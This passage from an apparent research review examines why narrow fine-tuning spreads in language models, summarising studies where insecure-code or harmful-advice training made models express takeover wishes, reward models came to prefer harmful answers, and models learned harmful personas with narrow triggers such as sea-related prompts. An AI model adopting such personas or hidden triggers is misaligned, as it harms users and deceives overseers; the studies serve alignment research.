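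Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect some of these meanings. They define a rule's complexity as the number of bits needed to describe it. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so they estimate its length from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule. The estimate therefore depends on the learner. They also suggest that pretraining shortens a rule's description by storing part of the rule in the model's weights.

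Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) divides earlier work into studies of how training proceeds and studies of architecture, which examine the functions a network computes when its weights are random. One architecture study estimated how often random weights that fit the training data perfectly would produce each function, and the estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found that function. On this account, as in singular learning theory, a simple rule is one that many settings of the weights produce.

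A rule with a shorter description is not always learned faster. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a location that depended on the digit. A rule based on the pixel is much shorter than one based on shape, because it needs only a list of ten locations, while a shape rule must cover all the ways people write each digit. But a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small batches of examples) relied on shape for most of the training run.

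When the researchers then made the pixel brighter, this training method lost its advantage on images without the pixel. They argue that this happened because gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, and a bright enough pixel becomes a stronger feature than the shape. Brightness corresponds to s in the two-weight derivation.

### Shortcuts in small networks

Most of the direct evidence for a simplicity bias comes from networks that classify images. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a network relies on an easy feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. Marty and colleagues describe a standard example, in which a network learns to tell waterbirds from land birds by checking the background for water.

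*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme version of this preference for simplicity. When a simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling the complex features left performance at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5, the level expected by chance. The pattern held across several types of network and on both artificial and image data.

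This work is six years old and used small models, and later studies found that the bias varies with the optimiser. Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam showed less of the bias than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, and on six datasets with misleading shortcuts they performed better on the tests where the shortcut failed. Dragutinović and colleagues studied Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, and found that it learns all the features at once instead of one at a time. In the digit experiment, the network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel than on the shape, the opposite of the network trained with stochastic gradient descent. Two developers who fine-tune on identical preference data could therefore get different scopes if they use different optimisers, although none of these studies tested preferences.

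In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the bias does harm. They replaced a network's standard activation functions, the small non-linear steps between its layers, with functions learned for each dataset. This made little difference to image classification, where the learned functions sometimes closely resembled the standard ones. It helped much more on tables of mixed data, on predicting numerical values, and on some shortcut problems and algorithmic tasks. Across 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more complex rules.

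They explain the tabular result by arguing that a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can require an abrupt change in the answer, and that such changes are hard for standard networks to learn. A preference limited to engineering also requires an abrupt change, at least for prompts near the edge of the field. If language models share this difficulty, the preference would spread beyond engineering even when the training data marked the boundary.

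There is some reason to think language models favour the simpler rule. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a model can often predict the next word in several ways, for example from a familiar phrase or from the meaning of the passage. Once the model learns the easiest one, the loss falls and there is less pressure to learn the others. The paper suggests finding the examples that a small model is slow to learn and repeating or rephrasing them. A low training loss on preference data is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the condition the trainers intended.

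### Twenty-nine ways to train on bad financial advice

Work on emergent misalignment addresses the question of scope more directly. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain, as researchers first reported for insecure code. If this broad behaviour is only one of several solutions that training could reach, changing the training procedure might lead to a narrower one.

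Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a dataset of risky financial advice. They used 29 learning-rate schedules, which varied the size of the training steps during a run. Some schedules reduced it smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data better than the other but still gave better-aligned answers to unrelated questions.

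They found no meaningful case. The largest such gap on a set of 24 questions was 16 to 17 points out of 100, probably because there were so few questions. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, the largest gap was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Runs that fitted the financial data better tended to give worse answers elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment score on the largest set.

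The result is consistent with a strong bias towards the broad solution, but the researchers used only one model and one dataset, and changed only the schedule. They also point out that the runs may have reached the same solution or different solutions that were all broad. Because every run began from the same model, the experiment can't distinguish a general bias towards simple rules from something particular that this model learned in pretraining.

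*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarises earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. The broad solution survived random disturbance better and achieved a lower loss for weight changes of the same size. In the two-weight derivation, the unconditional rule has this advantage when s is below 1, which suggests that the model's signal for the training context was fairly weak compared with its signal for harmful advice. This finding is probably the best evidence that simplicity, meaning small weights, explains the breadth of emergent misalignment.

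The rest of Zhang and colleagues' study counts against a fully context-blind rule. An unconditional bias should shift every answer by about the same amount, but the fine-tuned models became harmful on some questions and stayed harmless on others. The researchers used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict the scores afterwards, and the predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

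They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's activity on the test questions in much the same direction as on the training prompts, and that the changes were most similar where the two had overlapped before fine-tuning. In one middle layer, this prior overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the changes matched, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the final layer, the prior overlap explained only 26%. These findings fit the similarity view better because they imply that the scope is a matter of degree.

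### Reward models that learned to prefer harmful advice

Puri and Prakash tested how a preference spreads in reward models. They fine-tuned two strong public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, using 1,000 preference pairs from a single domain, either medicine or finance, for each run. In each pair, a plausible but harmful answer was labelled as better than a sound one. They also trained a control version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better.

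The researchers tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. A different language model wrote the pairs so that the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising a writing style. The table shows how often the Llama version scored the harmful answer higher, which it never did before fine-tuning.

| Domain | After medical training | After financial training | After politeness training |
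|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home and DIY safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |

The average across the seven domains new to each model was 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The models still worked as reward models, since their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models, fell by only about 5 points.

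The researchers traced the reversal to two changes inside the models. A reward model of this kind turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction, and scores the answer by how closely that direction matches a fixed scoring direction. An angle below 90° between the two gives a positive score. In the original Llama version, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°, a gap of 14.9°.

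Fine-tuning first moved the two kinds of answer closer together. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk by 70%, but sound answers still scored higher. The politeness training narrowed the gap in the same way, leaving about 1.2°, so harmful content was not the cause. The second change, a small rotation, appeared only after training on harmful answers. It moved the harmful answers past the sound ones, leaving them 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the scoring direction.

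After politeness training, the average lead of sound answers fell from 37 points to 3 in domains unrelated to the training data. The choice model leaves out this compression, because in that model the gap in quality, q, is fixed and training only adds a preference to it. A new preference worth 5 points would outweigh a lead of 3 but not a lead of 37. Narrow training might therefore strengthen a preference's effect in other contexts just by weakening the model's other reasons for choosing.

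Language models trained on the same pairs by direct preference optimisation moved towards the harmful answers while their representations of the two kinds of answer moved further apart, so Puri and Prakash did not show that the reversal requires compression. The preference also spread much less in language models. On a comparable measure, the Llama language model favoured the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training and 67% to 71% after, while the Qwen language model rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. The scope of the learned preference therefore differed greatly between learners trained on the same labels with a loss of the same form.

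The reversal had limits within the reward models as well. On open-ended questions that did not ask for advice in a particular domain, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The rate reached 90% for a question about a husband but was no more than 3% for one about historical figures. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points but remained above 85%. The models seem to have learned something like "prefer harmful advice when someone asks for advice", which is much broader than medicine or finance but still conditional.

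The study is hard to apply to harmless preferences for two reasons. First, the training labels contradicted a strong existing preference for sound answers, so the models had to change a great deal to fit them. Training a model to favour one of two equally good options requires much less change. Second, the researchers scored the politeness version only for harm. They did not test whether its preference for polite answers spread from medicine to other domains. That test would have been the closest match to the Bioalignment case.

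### Conditional rules that networks do learn

A general bias towards context-blind rules can't be overwhelming, because networks learn conditional rules readily when the data reward them. Marty and colleagues explain when this should happen by treating learning as data compression. The best rule is the one that minimises a total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its predictions

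As in singular learning theory, a more complex rule wins once its better fit outweighs its added complexity. Suppose that making the rule "choose biology" conditional requires a detector for engineering, which adds 40 bits. One-sided data fit both rules equally well, so no amount of such data favours adding the detector. A contrast example that favours the conditional rule by 9 to 1 saves about 3.2 bits, so 13 of them outweigh the added 40 bits. The number needed is the same whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million.

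They tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits from several artificial sources. The networks had to judge whether each digit was below or above 5, and in one version each image carried a small watermark that helped to identify its source. With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape. With more data, they switched to a rule that used the watermarks, because it predicted the training labels better. The switch came later when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

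The switch to watermarks replaces a simple rule that works everywhere with a complex one that depends on context, and the only encouragement for it came from the labels. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But the theory is consistent with the simplicity view for one-sided data and explains why that view fails elsewhere.

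Pretraining raises a harder problem for the simplicity view. The argument that a conditional rule needs an extra detector holds only if the learner has to build one. A pretrained language model already distinguishes engineering from medicine, so it may only need to connect an existing signal to the preference. The models that gave canned answers to questions about green ethics, but not to bets on engineering solutions, had made such a connection. Developers can also train a model to behave a certain way only when a particular prompt is present.

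Preferences in existing language models are often narrow. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave four models 4,442 prompts asking for opinions and identified cases in which a model kept giving the same answer although many were plausible. When they put the same choice in a different scenario, only about a quarter of the preferences persisted. The models had not been fine-tuned for the study, so the result doesn't show what kind of training produced each preference, and a new scenario may sometimes give a good reason for a new answer. Even so, if learners nearly always learned context-blind rules, far more of these preferences should have persisted.

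## The view that the model infers a speaker or value behind the data

People's preferences tend to come in groups. In American writing, a taste for country music often goes with conservative politics, and old-fashioned words go with old-fashioned opinions. A language model learns such patterns during pretraining because knowing what kind of person wrote a passage makes the next word easier to predict. The third view is that, during fine-tuning, the model uses these patterns to infer what kind of speaker would give a narrow set of answers, and then adopts that speaker's other preferences too. The scope of a learned preference would therefore depend on which preferences go together in people, so training could affect preferences on a distant subject but not on a closely related one.

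### Ten answers from an unknown speaker

Under Bayes' rule, small hints can add up quickly. Suppose a right-leaning speaker is 1.5 times as likely as a left-leaning one to give each of ten answers. Each answer is weak evidence on its own, but if the answers are independent, the ten ratios multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A learner that began with even odds would end up 98% confident that the speaker leans right.

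This confidence changes the learner's predictions about subjects that none of the ten answers mentioned. In the table, right-leaning speakers oppose a new environmental rule 70% of the time and left-leaning speakers 30%. All the figures are invented.

| Independent answers | Odds of a right-leaning speaker | Predicted chance of opposing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 54% |
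| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 69% |
| 200 | over a billion to 1 | 70% |

The prediction levels off at 70% however much evidence there is about the speaker, because such a speaker would give that answer only 70% of the time. If both kinds of speaker felt the same about a question, the ten answers would not change the prediction for that question.

The figure of 58 depends on the answers being independent, and answers in a training set rarely are. If 60% of right-leaning speakers like country music, compared with 40% of left-leaning ones, the first answer praising country music favours a right-leaning speaker by 1.5 to 1. Any country fan would give nine more answers like it, so the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. Ten answers on a variety of subjects would probably give odds between 1.5 to 1 and 58 to 1.

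The calculation also includes only two kinds of speaker. The same answers could come from a student preparing one side of a debate, or from a developer who deliberately collected right-leaning answers. A learner that gave weight to these possibilities would have less reason to extend the preference to other subjects.

In the Bioalignment case, the scope would depend on which speaker the model inferred from the training papers. It might infer a specialist in bioinspired engineering, who could be happy with synthetic solutions in other fields. If it inferred an environmentalist instead, it might start to favour herbal medicine and organic farming, even if no training paper recommended either. The model could also infer only a value, such as respect for living systems, rather than a whole speaker. That would affect its choices about ecosystems, as the Bioalignment researchers want, without also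 giving it an environmentalist's views on unrelated subjects such as tax.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a detailed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training, in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

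*The persona selection model* formally describes the pretrained model as containing a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Training on an input x paired with an output y raises the probability of personas that would respond to x with y and lowers the probability of the others. This is the ten-answers calculation with a very large number of possible speakers. To predict what an example will teach, a developer should ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

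After training, the model still has a distribution over personas, so the context of a conversation can shift which one it expresses. The theory therefore allows for conditional rules as well as unconditional biases. Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to earlier writers and say they are unsure how complete it is. For example, they leave open whether a model might have goals that do not belong to any persona.

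Anthropic uses similar reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document says that training on quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that Claude could conclude that it is "the kind of entity that cares more about covering" itself than about the person's needs.

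The rule in this example applies only to emotional topics, but the trait Claude might infer from it would apply everywhere. Anthropic describes this as its present understanding and cites no experiment for it in the passage. Still, the passage shows that Anthropic takes the speaker view seriously enough to prefer explaining its reasons over imposing bare rules.

### Insecure code, lotteries and bird names

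Much of the evidence comes from a series of papers by Betley and colleagues. In the paper that introduced emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The models then produced statements about harming humans or taking over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by considering what kind of person would insert security holes into someone else's code. That person might be malicious, a saboteur or someone with a sarcastic streak, and in each case would also behave badly in other conversations.

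A variation on the experiment supports their explanation. When researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, the broad misalignment disappeared. Writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging programmer, so it shouldn't suggest malice. But the training may instead have changed the model less, because a model that would already write insecure code when asked has little to learn from these examples.

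In a second paper, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when someone then asked such a model how it approached a choice between two lotteries, its answer was "Risk-seeking". The training on choices carried over to a description of the kind of agent that makes them. This fits the speaker view, although a simpler association between risky choices and the word "risk" might produce the same answer.

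Later studies give some support to the simpler reading. In one, researchers produced the self-description by training only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to the weights was also enough, but that the internal representations behind the self-descriptions were specific to each domain. A model that had inferred a single speaker would probably use a more general representation.

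Self-descriptions after emergent misalignment look more general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes a test in which models chose the word in a pair that better described them, such as "good" or "evil" and "trusted" or "feared". The researchers asked each question 500 times, in 20 wordings. According to the title, the models' self-descriptions shifted again when further training realigned them.

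This doesn't mean that models' accounts of themselves are generally reliable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, and the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Models may be able to report a strong trait that recent training gave them, and otherwise fall back on general beliefs about AI assistants. Asking a model about its preferences is therefore a poor way to find out how broad those preferences are.

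The third paper, on what Betley and colleagues call weird generalisation, has perhaps the clearest case of inference about a speaker. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who used those names would probably have lived when 38 was correct. A bias towards short descriptions does not explain the result, because "use old names for birds" is simpler than "speak as someone from the 19th century", at least as a written description.

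In another experiment from this work, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When a prompt set the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The model had learned a conditional rule even though the training examples came only from the good character, presumably because its earlier training data covered the plots of both films.

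The inference seems to depend on the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the bird names had a broad effect in GPT-4.1, a much weaker one in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and no significant effect in the small Qwen3-8B. The speaker view could explain this, since a smaller model may not have learned which century the names come from. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-14B, which isn't much larger. The researchers trained it to answer number prompts with old German city names, such as "Danzig", and it began to produce German nationalist material and Nazi-era history without being asked for it.

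They also trained a model to put a toxic ingredient in about 30% of its fish recipes while keeping its other recipes harmless. The model then gave other kinds of dangerous advice, mainly when the prompt mentioned something related to the sea. It had learned a conditional harmful persona, so a broad range of behaviour can still have a narrow trigger.

### Personas inside the model

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the model before fine-tuning. They often look for these traces with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally represent one recognisable idea.

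*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used this method on GPT-4o and found a feature that the researchers named the "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreak prompts meant to change which character the model takes itself to be playing. Artificially increasing the feature made the original model misaligned, and Marks and colleagues report that they could also use the feature to suppress misaligned behaviour.

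In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to traits such as sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening individual features in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and the researchers could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

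Chen and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found directions in a model's activity, called *persona vectors*, that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Both prompts and training data could shift a model along these directions. This is evidence for the view, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and can only give the model information about how to behave. If training shifts the model along the same directions, it may be supplying the same kind of information.

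These findings show that persona features help produce the behaviour, but they don't show that the model reached the persona by weighing evidence about a speaker. Training could strengthen a "villain" feature simply because it makes harmful answers more likely, and the wider harm would follow either way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) demonstrates the selection mechanism with examples in which a model contains several ways of behaving, and training changes which of them it expresses while leaving each one intact. The paper describes these examples as deliberately artificial, so they prove only that this can happen.

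### Sports teams and unpopular tastes

The speaker view makes the risky prediction that training a model on harmless tastes, which have no moral content of their own to spread, should also shift its other opinions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned from 98 examples to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and the other learned from 99 examples to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, and chose nine political questions in advance.

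The prediction failed. Both models' political answers changed a good deal, but in much the same way and with no clear lean in either direction. Both supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position, more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. The original model rated its support for America's immigration enforcement agency at 5 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the fine-tuned models often chose 0.

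Much of this change may be noise. When Terry asked the models to explain their more radical ratings, some said they had meant a different number. One explanation of a rating on abortion read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry also suggests that the models had simply learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

The data may also have given the model little basis for inferring a plausible speaker. Every example asked the same question about a favourite team, but the answers named dozens of different teams, and no real fan has 99 favourites. This could explain the failure, but Terry's result is still a reason not to rely on any stereotype to predict what a model will learn.

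In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff had more success with a prediction of this type. Models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating on tasks tended to like unpopular music and art. Woodruff reasoned that the link might also work in reverse, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes but nothing harmful. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment.

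Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. The unpopular tastes also caused misalignment when the answers stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the result held in a Qwen model. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on which tastes the model learns, not just on whether it has any.

It is less clear what the model infers from these answers. One reader of the post suggested that they might sound like those of an edgy person who enjoys breaking social norms, and proposed training on the same tastes expressed with embarrassment. Another asked whether the model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things, since many harmful opinions are also unpopular. That reader proposed asking it questions whose popular answer is harmful. A model that had only learned to say unpopular things should give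 the better answer, while one with an evil persona should give the popular one.

### Economics and music

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran a much larger test in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on datasets of 50 to 200 examples. The main datasets contained right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. Others contained 100 answers about musical taste, from the point of view of a working-class country music fan or a progressive fan of pop and hip-hop.

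They measured the breadth of the effect by scoring the political lean of answers on ten subjects that were absent from training, including criminal justice and medicine, and in eight everyday categories, such as food and holidays. The right-leaning economics data moved answers in most categories to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them to the left. Answers to negative-control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. An effect on every answer would have shown up there, so both the reach and the limits of the shift fit the speaker view.

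The researchers also gave the models 85 prompts on extreme right-wing views and 85 on extreme left-wing ones. Another model scored each answer for extremity from 0 to 1. Many of these prompts encourage extreme answers, so the researchers separately asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and counted how often the models gave extreme answers.

| Training data | Extremity on right-wing prompts | Extremity on left-wing prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
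|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-leaning music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-leaning music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

The first two columns of scores are poor evidence for an inferred speaker. Balanced economics data raised the score on right-wing prompts as much as right-leaning data did, and the right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones. Some of this increase probably occurred because the models became less resistant to leading questions in general. The open questions separate the models much better, but there are only eight of them, so the 28% figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 7% to 48%.

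Less obviously political data also caused shifts. Sixty-two practical business questions produced about three-quarters of the average shift from the economics data, and 50 answers on workplace policy, in the style of a human-resources consultant, produced about 90% of the leftward shift. The effect was much smaller in Google's Gemma-3 12B, where the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on the researchers' scale.

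Some details suggest that the models had picked up particular characters and had not just shifted left or right. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved to the right on personal relationships, by 0.18, but slightly to the left on the environment, by 0.09. The right-leaning economics model engaged with claims about race and intelligence when they were phrased in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories.

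Tone mattered as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style, the shifts became weaker. In a separate experiment on food safety, they trained the model on accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and it became more credulous about health, religion and even the weather. Its score for credulity about health rose by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who write in that voice often trust pseudoscience, though the facts in these answers gave the model no reason to do so.

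The speaker view doesn't easily explain one result. The researchers asked the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Models with right-leaning training preferred right, clockwise and starboard, while those with left-leaning training preferred left and anticlockwise. Inferring a conservative speaker would give a model no obvious reason to prefer turning right. The models seem to have linked the two meanings of the word "right", so at least part of the spread comes from verbal association and doesn't require a speaker.

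### Prompting compared with training

A language model can infer a speaker from examples in its prompt without being trained on them. Graham and colleagues used such examples, a method called *few-shot prompting*, to separate what fine-tuning added from what the model could infer without it. They put five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's instructions, presented them as its own past answers, and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples and averaged the results.

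The table compares the shifts from fine-tuning (FT) with those from few-shot prompting (FS). Negative numbers are shifts to the right. The first row covers new questions on the same subject as the training data, and the last row gives the average across all ten political subjects.

| Subject | Right economics, FT | Right economics, FS | Left economics, FT | Left economics, FS | Popular music, FT | Popular music, FS |
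|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | -0.26 | -0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | -0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.22 |
| Environment | -0.32 | -0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | -0.14 | -0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Average of ten | -0.21 | -0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.16 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting shows which way fine-tuning will move a model, and that fine-tuning moves it further. The left-leaning economics data fit this well, since prompting produced about 70% of the average shift. The answers written like a wellness magazine also fit well, since prompting raised the health credulity score by 0.14 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.49.

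The results in the other columns are less consistent. The popular-music examples, which argued for an open attitude to all kinds of music, had about as much effect in a prompt as in training. The right-leaning economics examples had almost no effect on other subjects in a prompt, and moved answers on criminal justice slightly in the wrong direction. The researchers observe that the gap between prompting and training is largest where safety training would normally suppress an answer. GPT-4.1 may have inferred a right-leaning speaker from the prompt but did not extend the imitation to sensitive subjects.

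Two datasets from other researchers show that prompting can reproduce most of the effect of fine-tuning or none of it. On data from a study that trained a model to claim to be conscious and then measured its other preferences, prompting averaged 27.4%, compared with 31.5% for fine-tuning. With Betley and colleagues' insecure code, prompting produced no broad misalignment. A prompt is therefore an easy way to preview what fine-tuning might do, but a prompt with no effect is weak evidence that the training is safe.

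### What training adds

The direction of the shift often follows from what the examples suggest about a speaker, which explains why prompting and fine-tuning usually shift the model in the same direction. The size of the shift needs a further explanation, and there are several candidates.

The comparison gave the prompted model five examples and the fine-tuned one up to 200, so inference could still explain the difference. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a right-leaning speaker, and each independent example again favors that speaker by a ratio of 1.5. Five examples would leave the probability of that speaker below 1%, but twenty would raise it to 77%. A test with 200 examples in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of evidence.

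Repetition may also matter, because the researchers trained for four epochs, or complete passes through the data. An ideal Bayesian learner gains nothing from reading the same answer again, but gradient descent adjusts the weights on every pass. A learner that counted the same ten answers as new evidence on all four passes would reach odds of about 11 million to 1, instead of 58 to 1.

Overconfidence still can't explain a model that goes further than its inferred speaker would. After training on dry answers about taxation and similar subjects, the right-leaning economics model gave an extreme answer to "What do you think about Jewish people?" in 70% of samples. Few free-market economists would give such answers. Either the model inferred a more extreme speaker than the data suggest, or training strengthened the associated opinions beyond what any inference would justify. The one-sided training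 loss could contribute to this strengthening, since it keeps rewarding a stronger preference after the labels are already very likely.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the best evidence on how this added strength behaves. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, and varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training, among other settings. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour inside that domain and outside it. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

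Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The intercept α and the slope β depended on the pair of domains but were roughly the same across models. Changing most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line. Longer or faster training therefore strengthened the behaviour in both domains together, as the division between direction and size predicts.

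The slope for sycophancy was close to 1, so sycophantic models flattered users about as much in new domains as in the training domain. A flatterer would likely flatter people on any subject. The slopes for unsafe advice were usually lower, so that behaviour usually weakened outside the training domain.

However, the researchers could change the slope for unsafe advice by choosing which layers of the network to train. When they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Assuming an intercept of zero for illustration, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 79% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. Both cases used the same training answers, and therefore the same evidence about a speaker, so inference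 from the data can't be the only thing that sets the scope.

It is similarly hard to predict which questions a persona will affect. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) observes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalise, and that their predictions rely on rules of thumb. The speaker view can often explain a result convincingly once it is known, but Terry's experiment shows that a plausible explanation can fail when used to make a prediction in advance. Graham and colleagues write in their conference slides that they "don't really know the mechanism yet". Zhang and colleagues also found that the harm varied between questions and was partly predictable from the model's activity before fine-tuning, whereas a single villainous persona should be fairly villainous on all of them.

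## The view that a learned preference spreads by similarity

The fourth view holds that a preference learned in fine-tuning is strongest on prompts that the model represents similarly to its training data, and weakens as prompts become less similar. On this view, the preference extends beyond the training context but not to every prompt.

Similarity here depends on how the model represents prompts, and may differ from what a person would consider similar. Two prompts are similar if their activations, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, point in nearly the same direction. Two prompts on unrelated subjects can be similar by this measure, perhaps because both ask for advice.

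### Predicting harm from distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the idea on six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their training data were insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They followed the same steps for 12 combinations of model and dataset:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts and record its activations at a middle layer, at the last token of each prompt.
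2. Average these activations to find the centre of the training data.
3. Run the original model on 822 test prompts and compute the cosine distance of each from the centre. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 0° gives a distance of 0 and an angle of 60° gives 0.5.
4. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil).
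5. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into groups of up to 20, and compare distance with the average score in each group.

The test prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers kept only those that a small model had answered harmfully when told to be evil, because some requests, such as translating a sentence, leave little room for harm.

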